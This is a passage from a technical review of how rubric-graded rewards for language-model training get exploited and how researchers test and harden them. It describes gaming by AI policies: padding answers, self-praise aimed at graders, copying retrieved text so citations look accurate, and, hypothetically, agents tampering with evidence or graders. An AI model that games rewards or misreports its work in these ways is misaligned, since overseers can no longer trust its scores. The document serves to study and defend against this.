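The answers became so much longer that they almost certainly lost conciseness. It is less certain that their overall quality fell, because that depends on how a reader weighs coverage against length and errors.

### Mistakes among the best answers

An omission may do little harm early in training, when the rubric mostly has to separate poor answers from decent ones. Later it has to separate good answers from excellent ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind TRCA, argue in *Chasing the Tail* that scoring errors matter most here.

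Their argument starts from a common version of reinforcement learning that balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is $\beta$. The policy that strikes the best balance produces an answer $y$ with probability

$$
\pi_r(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},
$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's probability under the original model and $r(y)$ is its reward. With $\beta=0.1$, training favors an answer that scores 1 over one that scores 0.5 by a factor of about 150, compared with the original model.

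To see what errors in the reward do, suppose true quality is an answer's rank among the original model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer from the original model then has an average quality of 0.5. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with training score $u$, the average quality after training is

$$
\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.
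$$

The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. Average quality after training is 0.90 if the reward ranks every answer correctly, and still about 0.90 if it reverses the order of the worse half. If it reverses the order of the better half instead, quality falls to 0.60, because mid-quality answers now get the highest scores.

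Zhang and colleagues plot similar cases and find that, once training has moved the policy far enough from the original model, ranking just the top 10% correctly brings performance close to the best possible result. When the errors are at the top, performance can look acceptable at first and then collapse as training continues.

The theorem assumes that the training score depends only on true quality, so equally good answers must get equal scores. An incomplete rubric breaks this assumption, since a short accurate answer and a long flawed one might be equally useful but score 3/5 and 5/5. The theorem also assumes that scores are spread as evenly as true quality, but a rubric with five equally weighted criteria has only six possible scores and will produce many ties. Finally, the theorem describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. It is a good reason to check the best answers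 first, but it can't predict how much harm a particular omission will do.

### Criteria that separate good from excellent

To apply this idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from each prompt, then compare two existing answers and add or refine criteria to capture their differences. When this process is repeated, each round compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion for mentioning urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

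They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric. The table shows the results on health questions. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from stronger models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Rubric written from | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
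| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great answers from several models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the simplest rubric to 49.6% with the last kind. In longer runs, policies trained with the simplest rubrics, or with rubrics based on a single pair, improved early and then declined quickly. Those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer before declining.

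It is less clear whether these gains came from greater accuracy in judging the best answers. Zhang and colleagues tested how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers. Agreement rose from 40.3% for the simplest rubrics to 49.2% for those using four pairs of great answers, and was 47.9% when those pairs came from several models. This last kind of rubric trained the best policy, though it was not the most accurate on this test. Ties counted as wrong, so part of the rise may reflect fewer ties.

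GPT-4.1 also decided the wins in the table. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that differences in preference between the rubric writer and the final judge would not affect the result. But this means the win rates measure how well a policy matched the preferences of the model that wrote its rubric. HealthBench is more independent, though Mahmoud and colleagues count 76.1% of its weight as presence-based.

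A rubric can be incomplete even if it has a criterion that separates two strong answers. The imaging criterion is still presence-based, since an answer meets it by mentioning the scan. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with RubricHub rubrics, which came from a process with a similar step, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model.

### Testing rubrics with hostile answers

Deliberately writing bad answers can expose a rubric's gaps before training. In a test from *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), GPT-4o tries to write an answer that satisfies the rubric but is poor in ways the rubric doesn't cover, then rates the answer's quality from 0 to 10. A high rating suggests a thorough rubric, because even an answer designed to exploit it had to be fairly good.

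*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher test, with 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. One task supplies documents about ivermectin and COVID-19 and asks for a single probability that the drug prevents certain outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so they support no such figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, a false claim that treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer that followed the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation of why the documents give no probability scored 36.

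Each task comes with a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The test works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
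4. Claude Opus 5 checks the hostile answer against the certificate.

The rubric fails if the hostile answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. The type of task mattered more than which model wrote the rubric. Rubrics by three Claude models failed on 52% to 60% of tasks where the evidence was insufficient, but on none of the tasks where the question rested on a false premise.

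On 45 especially hard tasks, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Qin and colleagues picked these tasks because earlier rubrics had failed on them, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make. Rubrics written directly from the certificates never failed, but this is weak evidence for them because failure was judged against the same certificates.

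The failure rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker and kept the same 45 rubrics, hostile answers and scores, the failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the benchmark's authors marked 40 answers and agreed with an Opus checker on 38, but that small sample doesn't show which checker was right about the hostile answers where the checkers disagreed. Chance also affects whether a rubric fails. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, there were 27 tasks where some of its rubrics failed and others didn't.

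The rubrics did much better without an attacker. For each of 18 hard tasks, a Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and Haiku picked the best using a rubric written by an Opus model. On 13 tasks at least one answer was honest, and Haiku picked an honest one every time. The other five tasks had no honest answer for even a perfect rubric to reward. Training puts more pressure on a rubric than choosing among five answers does, but the policy doesn't normally get to read the rubric as the attacker did. Qin and colleagues did not train a model, so the failure rate under training remains unknown.

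## Ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit

An adversarial answer that earns an undeserved high score shows what the rubric is missing, so developers can use attacks like those by Qin and colleagues to repair a rubric before training. During training, they can change the criteria, vary which ones count, or add penalties for known tricks. Without changing the rubric, it can also help to use a stronger training grader, stop when the self-internalization gap peaks, or have an agent read the training logs.

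### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method of Yang and colleagues, alternates between attacks and repairs:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacker writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
3. The grader marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
4. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the marks, checks that the defect is real and serious.
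5. A repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
6. The grader marks the answer again, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived. The new rubric takes effect only if the answer now loses credit and the reviewer approves.

The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. The rubrics hardly get longer (on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria), so most repairs probably reword existing criteria.

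Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer. They used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for every role except the grader. The repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which compares strong answers. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The gain depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On the benchmark JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

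They then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% using the unrepaired rubrics and at most 32.4% using the other methods. These rates are adjusted for answer length because a model can often raise its score by writing more. However, the AlpacaEval judge was GPT-4.1 and the training grader was GPT-4.1-mini, so the two may share biases. Yang and colleagues describe the results as indirect evidence against reward hacking. A more direct test would compare the training score with a reference panel's score throughout training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

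The rule for accepting a repair is also weak, because the flawed answer only has to lose some credit, not score below a good answer. In the sunburn example, adding a criterion against false advice lowered the long, harmful answer's score but still left it ahead of the short, accurate one. RubricArmor could accept a repair like that even though training would still favour the harmful answer. Making the new criterion a critical node would solve the problem, but RubricArmor gives all criteria equal weight.

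The method also depends on the quality judge, whose mistakes can become criteria. This risk is serious because Qin and colleagues' results depended heavily on which model checked the hostile answers.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

An attacker has to guess how the policy will exploit the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds criteria at every training step, based on what the policy has just written.

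For each prompt, the software collects answers from the current policy and from a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It is prompted to look for what separates helpful answers from those that exploit the grading. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, and the grader uses them alongside the original rubric.

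In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this. One usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. The original rubric scores them equally, but comparing the answers can produce a new criterion that separates them.

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error from missing criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the average update under the full set and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the average update under the rubric. Then

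$$
\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k| ,
$$

where $\pi_\theta(o\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $o$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. The bound holds because a missing criterion can change an answer's score by at most its weight. Finding more of the missing criteria therefore lowers the maximum error. But this assumes that the grader is accurate and that the new criteria are genuine and have the right weights. A mistaken criterion adds an error of its own.

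One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 prompts with human-written rubrics. Adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over using the human rubrics alone. For prompts held out from training, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers against only the original human rubrics, so the added criteria could not inflate the test score. The tests also included GPQA, which has an answer key.

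### Evolving rubrics for a research agent

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that searches the web and scientific papers, using rubrics that change during training. Before training, their software runs a search on each question, and a model writes criteria from the results. These initial criteria stay in the rubric throughout training.

At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's attempts at a question, including their search results. It then writes positive criteria for strengths and useful facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which the policy may do because it makes its citations look accurate. Seeing every attempt gives GPT-4.1 an advantage over the policy, because it can turn a fact that only one attempt found into a criterion for all of them.

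To limit the amount of grading, the software removes added criteria on which every attempt scores the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. Removing a criterion with identical scores does no harm at that step, because it has no effect on the GRPO update. But this means the software also removes the penalty for copying once no attempt copies text, and GPT-4.1 has to detect copying again if it returns.

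Favouring criteria whose scores vary widely may also be a mistake. In Lyu and colleagues' crafting game, rewarding rubrics for widely spread scores lowered success. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar result on medical questions, where giving more weight to criteria with varied verdicts scored lower than ordinary training (27.0% versus 28.2%). That result comes from a single run of a simplified version of the weighting method.

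DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent, averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks after learning to imitate GPT-5's research. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.6, close to OpenAI Deep Research's 64.9. The gain came from the whole training process, including the initial criteria and separate rewards for searching and citing, so it does not measure how much the evolving criteria added. Zhu and colleagues' agent, trained on fixed rubrics, scored about the same as DR Tulu with far fewer rollouts, which suggests that evolving criteria may not be necessary. Shao and colleagues report 27,000 GPU hours for their final run, almost three times the figure Zhu and colleagues give for DR Tulu, which may be for an earlier version.

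### Changing how the score is calculated

A new criterion may do little if the scoring method dilutes its effect. Suppose a policy starts inventing statistics. If the grader gives one overall mark, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower that mark, whereas a separate penalty would have a clear effect. *EvoRS* describes a system that can revise the criteria, how the grader scores them, and the formula that combines the scores. For example, it could replace part of an average with a gate.

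Every five training steps, an agent reads recent answers and a breakdown of their scores to find where the reward is failing. It proposes several limited changes, and the software scores the same saved answers with the current reward and with each proposal. A proposal takes effect only if it corrects the failures, leaves the scores of sound answers intact and still distinguishes between answers to the same prompt.

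The EvoRS team trained Qwen3-4B for creative writing and role-play. To measure reward hacking, they listed hacking patterns before comparing the methods and checked all outputs without knowing which method had produced them. Three language models judged quality.

| Training reward | Hacking rate, writing | Hacking rate, role-play | Quality, writing | Quality, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 6.1% | 54.9 | 60.9 |
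| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 14.7% | 8.5% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | 11.0% | 9.6% | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The gain over a fixed rubric is tiny in writing quality but substantial in role-play. DR Tulu's method was also at a disadvantage, because these tasks involve no searches that could supply new facts. A count based on a fixed list of hacking patterns misses tricks that nobody thought to include.

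Role-play quality was 61.2 when EvoRS could change only the criteria, and 60.6, slightly below the untrained model, when training used the final EvoRS reward from the start. The final reward may correct faults that appear only late in training and so give poor guidance at the beginning. If so, even a very good fixed rubric may not suit every stage of training.

### When the rubric drifts with the policy

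Changing a rubric during training makes scores harder to compare over time, because a higher score may reflect an easier rubric. The rubric can also drift towards rewarding whatever the policy already does. The risk is greatest when one model writes both the answers and the criteria. In Mei and colleagues' experiment with self-written rubrics, training broke down in the fifth round.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, also train one model, Qwen3-8B, in both roles, but they control when each role learns. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, grades the answers and does not change. The software sorts each group of answers to a prompt as follows:

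- If the scores differ clearly, the group trains the policy.
- If the scores are nearly equal and the answers are alike, the software skips the group.
- If the scores are nearly equal but the answers vary, the software treats the rubric as faulty and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

When many groups have high, nearly equal scores, training switches to the rubric writer. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the old rubric's score for the saved higher-scoring answer minus its score for the other answer, and let $m_{\text{new}}$ be the same difference under a new rubric. The new rubric earns

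$$
\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right),
$$

where clip limits the result to between −1 and 1. Training returns to the policy once the rubric writer stops improving.

This reward can reinforce the old rubric's mistakes. Suppose the old rubric gave two answers 0.71 and 0.70. A new rubric that gives them 0.80 and 0.60 gets the maximum reward of 1, and one that gives them 0.60 and 0.80 gets −1. If the second answer is better, the rubric writer gets the full penalty for correcting the error. If the old scores were tied, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which answer the new rubric should score higher. The saved pairs come from groups in which the old rubric gave the answers nearly equal scores, so its rankings of them are especially unreliable. Lyu and colleagues' system, SERA, avoids this problem by ranking attempts by their actual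 outcomes.

Despite this weakness, the method worked fairly well over 500 policy updates. The model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a method that switches roles every 50 steps and 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. The benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge, have checkable answers, so the model could not raise its score by exploiting a lenient grader. But these scores don't show whether the rubrics still reward good open-ended work, and drift could take longer than 500 updates to cause visible harm.

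Other methods limit drift by keeping part of the reward fixed or testing each change. Rezaei and colleagues keep all the human-written criteria, and Shao and colleagues keep the criteria from before training. EvoRS compares old and new rewards on the same answers, but the language model it uses to diagnose failures can still be wrong.

### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, always leaving at least three. If a policy has learned to satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, the trick earns credit only in the steps that include this criterion.

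The software must score all the policy's attempts at a prompt on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Answer A meets criteria 1 to 4, and answer B meets only 1 and 2. If the software scored A on criteria 4, 5 and 6 and B on criteria 1, 2 and 3, A would get 1/3 and B 2/3, so training would favour the worse answer. With a shared subset, B can tie with A but never score higher, because A meets every criterion that B meets.

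The method adds noise that affects some answers more than others. Let $u_i$ be answer $i$'s weighted score minus the group average under the full rubric. If the software drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the corresponding difference $\tilde u_i$ on the remaining criteria has

$$
\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i]=(1-f)\,u_i,\qquad
\operatorname{Var}[\tilde u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2 ,
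$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the answer's result on that criterion minus the group average. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of the average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With $f=0.5$, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the typical random variation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gives a less steady training signal than broad improvement does. This is a plausible explanation for the method's effect, but the experiments don't establish it.

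In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-8B during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the trained model's answers to medical questions from HealthBench-Hard and science questions from ResearchQA.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
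| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline that follows the best score. In science, the policy trained with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its best, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping training at the right time would help more, since the best version without dropout scored 67.5, well above the late average of 57.4 with dropout. Dropout is most useful when developers can't reliably tell when to stop.

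Dropout rates of 30% to 50% gave most of the benefit. At 60%, the late medical score was 27.7, slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of the task. Smaller models also benefited in most settings, though the best rate varied.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several of them repeat the same requirement. In one medical rubric, several differently worded criteria require the age range in which an elbow injury is common. If the software drops each of two such criteria with a probability of 50%, it removes both only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. At the same nominal dropout rate, this raised late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes.

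Neither version can supply a missing requirement or correct a wrong verdict. At 50% dropout, the training grader still gave credit that Claude rejected on 37% of all the medical criteria. Randomly removing criteria would also be risky in a rubric tree. If the software dropped the critical price check in the hotel example, that step would reward hotels the traveller can't afford. Developers could exempt such checks, but the experiments did not test this. Almost every setting had only one training run.

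### Penalties for known tricks

Developers can also write criteria that penalise tricks they have already seen. *AdvancedIF* (2025) does this when training models to follow complex instructions. A model generates a rubric for each instruction, and a grader trained for the purpose checks the policy's answers against it. A fixed set of extra criteria covers known tricks, including text written to persuade the grader. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of an answer that introduces its own advice as "the most relevant".

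A standing penalty works from the first training step, before the trick becomes common. This would have helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge but then did the most damage. Graders probably also find it easier to spot self-praise when a criterion covers it than to stop it from influencing their other verdicts. But the penalty has to outweigh the bonus for self-praise, which was 0.5 in those experiments, so a criterion worth a tenth of the rubric would not have removed the incentive.

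Fixed penalties do not help with new tricks. They also do little about near misses, such as an answer that names a drug but leaves out the required dose, because there is no particular phrase to penalise. Catching such answers would require a better grader or a more precise criterion.

### Comparing the defences

| Source | Main target | Tested on | Who or what judged the results | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
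| Yang and colleagues | Missing or vague criteria | Text answers | Preference labels and GPT-4.1 | Up to seven rounds per rubric, before training |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Missing criteria and some grader errors | Text answers | Language models and answer keys | Extra answers and eight comparisons per prompt at each step |
| Shao and colleagues | Both | A research agent with search tools | Benchmark rubrics that people wrote or checked | New criteria at each step |
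| *EvoRS* | Both | Writing and role-play | Three language models | Diagnosis and testing every five steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Criteria that no longer separate answers | Text answers | Mostly answer keys and code tests | Training the rubric writer |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Grader errors | Text answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Almost none |
| *AdvancedIF* | Grader errors from known tricks | Conversations with complex instructions | A human-annotated benchmark | Writing the penalties and training a grader |

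People wrote criteria or labels for several of these tests, but the main quality scores came from language models or answer keys rather than from people comparing the finished work. RubricArmor repairs the rubric before training and Rubric Dropout varies it during training, so the two could be used together. Yang and colleagues call them complementary, but they tested RubricArmor on its own.

Only Shao and colleagues tested their defence on an agent that uses tools, and those tools were for searching and reading. An agent that can edit files or run code might alter the evidence instead of exploiting the rubric. Better criteria would not prevent that, so such an agent also needs a grader it can't tamper with, such as Gandalf.

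## Whether higher rubric scores mean better work

Scoring a trained policy on new tasks with the same kind of rubric used in training is an obvious check, but it does not independently show that the work is better. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for rubric grading, reports on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to follow complex instructions, with criteria curated by experts. The model's average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and its answers became a third shorter, so padding does not explain the gain. But training was meant to raise this same kind of score, and the developers had also used those 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep.

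To show that the work itself improved, researchers need a measure from outside the rubric, such as hidden tests or expert opinion. Most comparisons of rubric scores with such measures use work by a model that never trained on the rubric, so they can't show whether a higher score still means better work after training.

### Code patches and hidden tests

Software engineering is a convenient field for checking rubrics because many tasks already come with tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues with hidden tests for each fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code repository and wrote a rubric for each issue. GPT-5 marked proposed fixes, called patches, against the rubric without running any code.

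The criteria cover the requirements in the issue, the expected behaviour when the program runs, the size and location of the edit, and cheating, such as weakening existing tests. Each has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is a weighted average.

Raghavendra and colleagues measured how well the scores separate patches that pass the hidden tests from patches that fail, using ROC-AUC. If $S_{\text{pass}}$ is the score of a randomly chosen passing patch and $S_{\text{fail}}$ the score of a randomly chosen failing one, then

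$$
\text{ROC-AUC}=P(S_{\text{pass}}>S_{\text{fail}})+\tfrac12\,P(S_{\text{pass}}=S_{\text{fail}}).
$$

Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For patches by Qwen3-32B, the ROC-AUC was 0.886, so a passing patch outscored a failing one almost nine times out of ten. However, the two patches can come from different issues. If patches for hard issues generally score lower, that raises the ROC-AUC without helping a method like GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task.

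Choosing among attempts at the same issue is a closer test. Two models each wrote 16 patches per issue, and the table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch that an agent wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's estimate of whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
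| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-Coder produced at least one passing patch in 16 attempts on 65.6% of the issues. On those issues, the highest-scoring patch passed 83% of the time, compared with 60% for a patch chosen at random. The rubrics therefore rank attempts well, though they sometimes give the top score to a patch that fails.

Some of those failures may be due to faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Claude may therefore have remembered some of the real fixes when it wrote the criteria. If so, rubrics for unfamiliar code would do worse. Writing the rubric without access to the repository lowered the result by only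 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B. The issue descriptions may contain most of what the rubrics need, but Claude's memory of the fixes could also explain part of why the drops were small.

Many rubric criteria are of little use. GPT-5 audited criteria for 100 issues, using each issue's hidden tests and original fix for reference. Where the rubric and tests agreed about a patch, GPT-5 classed 22% of the rubric judgments as low in value, for example because they were trivial or too specific. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classed 46% of the negative rubric judgments as low in value. The other 54% mostly concerned missed root causes and unhandled edge cases. In one example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because a component called a renderer was missing. The patch returned an empty box in that case, and it passed the tests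 but scored poorly on the rubric.

These percentages come from GPT-5, which had also graded the patches, so it may have judged its own grading errors to be correct. The scores of the original human fixes are a better check. These fixes all pass the tests but averaged only 0.82 on Claude's rubrics, partly because the rubrics were too specific about where to make the edit. Training on those scores would reduce the policy's reward for sound fixes that differ from what the rubric writer expected.

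Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a model on the scores, and they leave the problem of reward hacking to future work. The closest evidence from a trained agent comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who used rubrics to train an agent in AppWorld's everyday apps. Training improved its results on unit tests that were not used in the reward.

### Research plans before and after training

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), experts compared research plans that a model wrote before and after rubric training. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is given only a research goal, such as designing a system that improves the documentation of software tools based on how language models use them, and writes a plan for reaching it. Another model extracted the goals from published papers, along with ten criteria per goal that a valid plan should meet.

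A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans during training. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines and listed any violations, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or unnecessary cost. A criterion counted as met only if the grader found no violations. Plans kept getting longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words.

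They then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. The table shows how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Thorough and sound investigation | 72.5% |
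| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric training modestly improved the plans overall. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also checked the plans against the criteria themselves and judged that the share of criteria met had risen from 73.8% to 79.8%, so the training grader's mistakes can't fully explain the gain.

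When all three experts agreed about a goal, they preferred the trained model 31 times and the original twice. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on every goal, one would expect about 34 unanimous decisions for it and 3 against, so the observed split is no more decisive than the 70% figure. The study therefore shows that the plans were better on average but gives little idea of which plans improved. This may also be why a jury of three frontier models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus on individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297.

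The experts' complaints about complexity match a problem seen during training. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger grader not used for the reward, scored the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort, while the training grader scored them as increasingly efficient. The rubric did cover efficiency, as one of the seven guidelines, but the training grader could not assess it well.

After about 120 training steps, the overall scores began to diverge too. The training grader's score kept rising, but Claude's lagged behind, and the plans filled up with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts evaluated a model from before the divergence. Their verdict supports rubric training combined with a stronger grader used to decide when to stop. The experts might have liked a later version less, even though its training reward was higher.

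The 73.4% figure for better results is a prediction, because nobody carried out the plans. Experts judged only the machine-learning plans, so the evidence for medicine and other sciences comes from the jury of models, which scored plans against the same kind of rubric. Training raised those scores by 12% to 22% in relative terms, but the jury agreed only weakly with experts on the machine-learning plans, which is a reason for caution.

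### How far experts agree about professional work

Experts may not provide a much more reliable standard for judging spreadsheets, legal documents or design files. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared finished pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour, so Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. The grader compares whole pieces of work without a rubric, so its results don't test rubric scores directly, but they give an idea of how well any automatic score could match expert preferences.

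Each verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is an expert's verdict and $A$ the grader's, their agreement is the average of

$$
1-|H-A|.
$$

By this measure, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8%. A grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%, because it could never be off by more than half a point. The actual grader's margin over that baseline was at most about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

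By comparison, the investment bankers in BankerToolBench agreed on 84.6% of individual criteria. The tasks and measures differ, but graders can probably agree more easily on whether a memo contains a certain figure than on which of two memos is better. A rubric can therefore make grading more consistent without settling which memo is better for the client.

The automatic grader agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, which is the work a developer would most need it to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own output. Agreement between the grader and experts, and among experts themselves, was highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. If training brings a policy's work closer to professional standard, the remaining differences will be harder to judge, both for experts and for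 the automatic grader. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automatic grader could not grade them reliably.

These comparisons all used fixed outputs. GDPval did not train an agent against the automatic grader.

### Writing that graders prefer to the original

Researchers at Meta removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), language-model judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. If published experts write better than language models, the judges consistently preferred the worse text.

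Using a rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each section in the usual way, the machine-written version scored higher in every comparison. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalise deliberate omissions. An introduction that mentions every experiment is usually worse than one that explains the problem, even though it covers more.

*LitReview Arena* (2026), a platform on which experts compare literature reviews, shows a similar reversal. Experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but a Qwen model judging overall usefulness rated them at 310 on the Elo scale used in chess and rated GPT-5.2's reviews at 2490. With a gap that large, the model would favour GPT-5.2 in practically every comparison. It did better on coverage of the literature, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.552 with the experts', and worse on whether the evidence supported the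 claims, on structure and on suggestions for further research.

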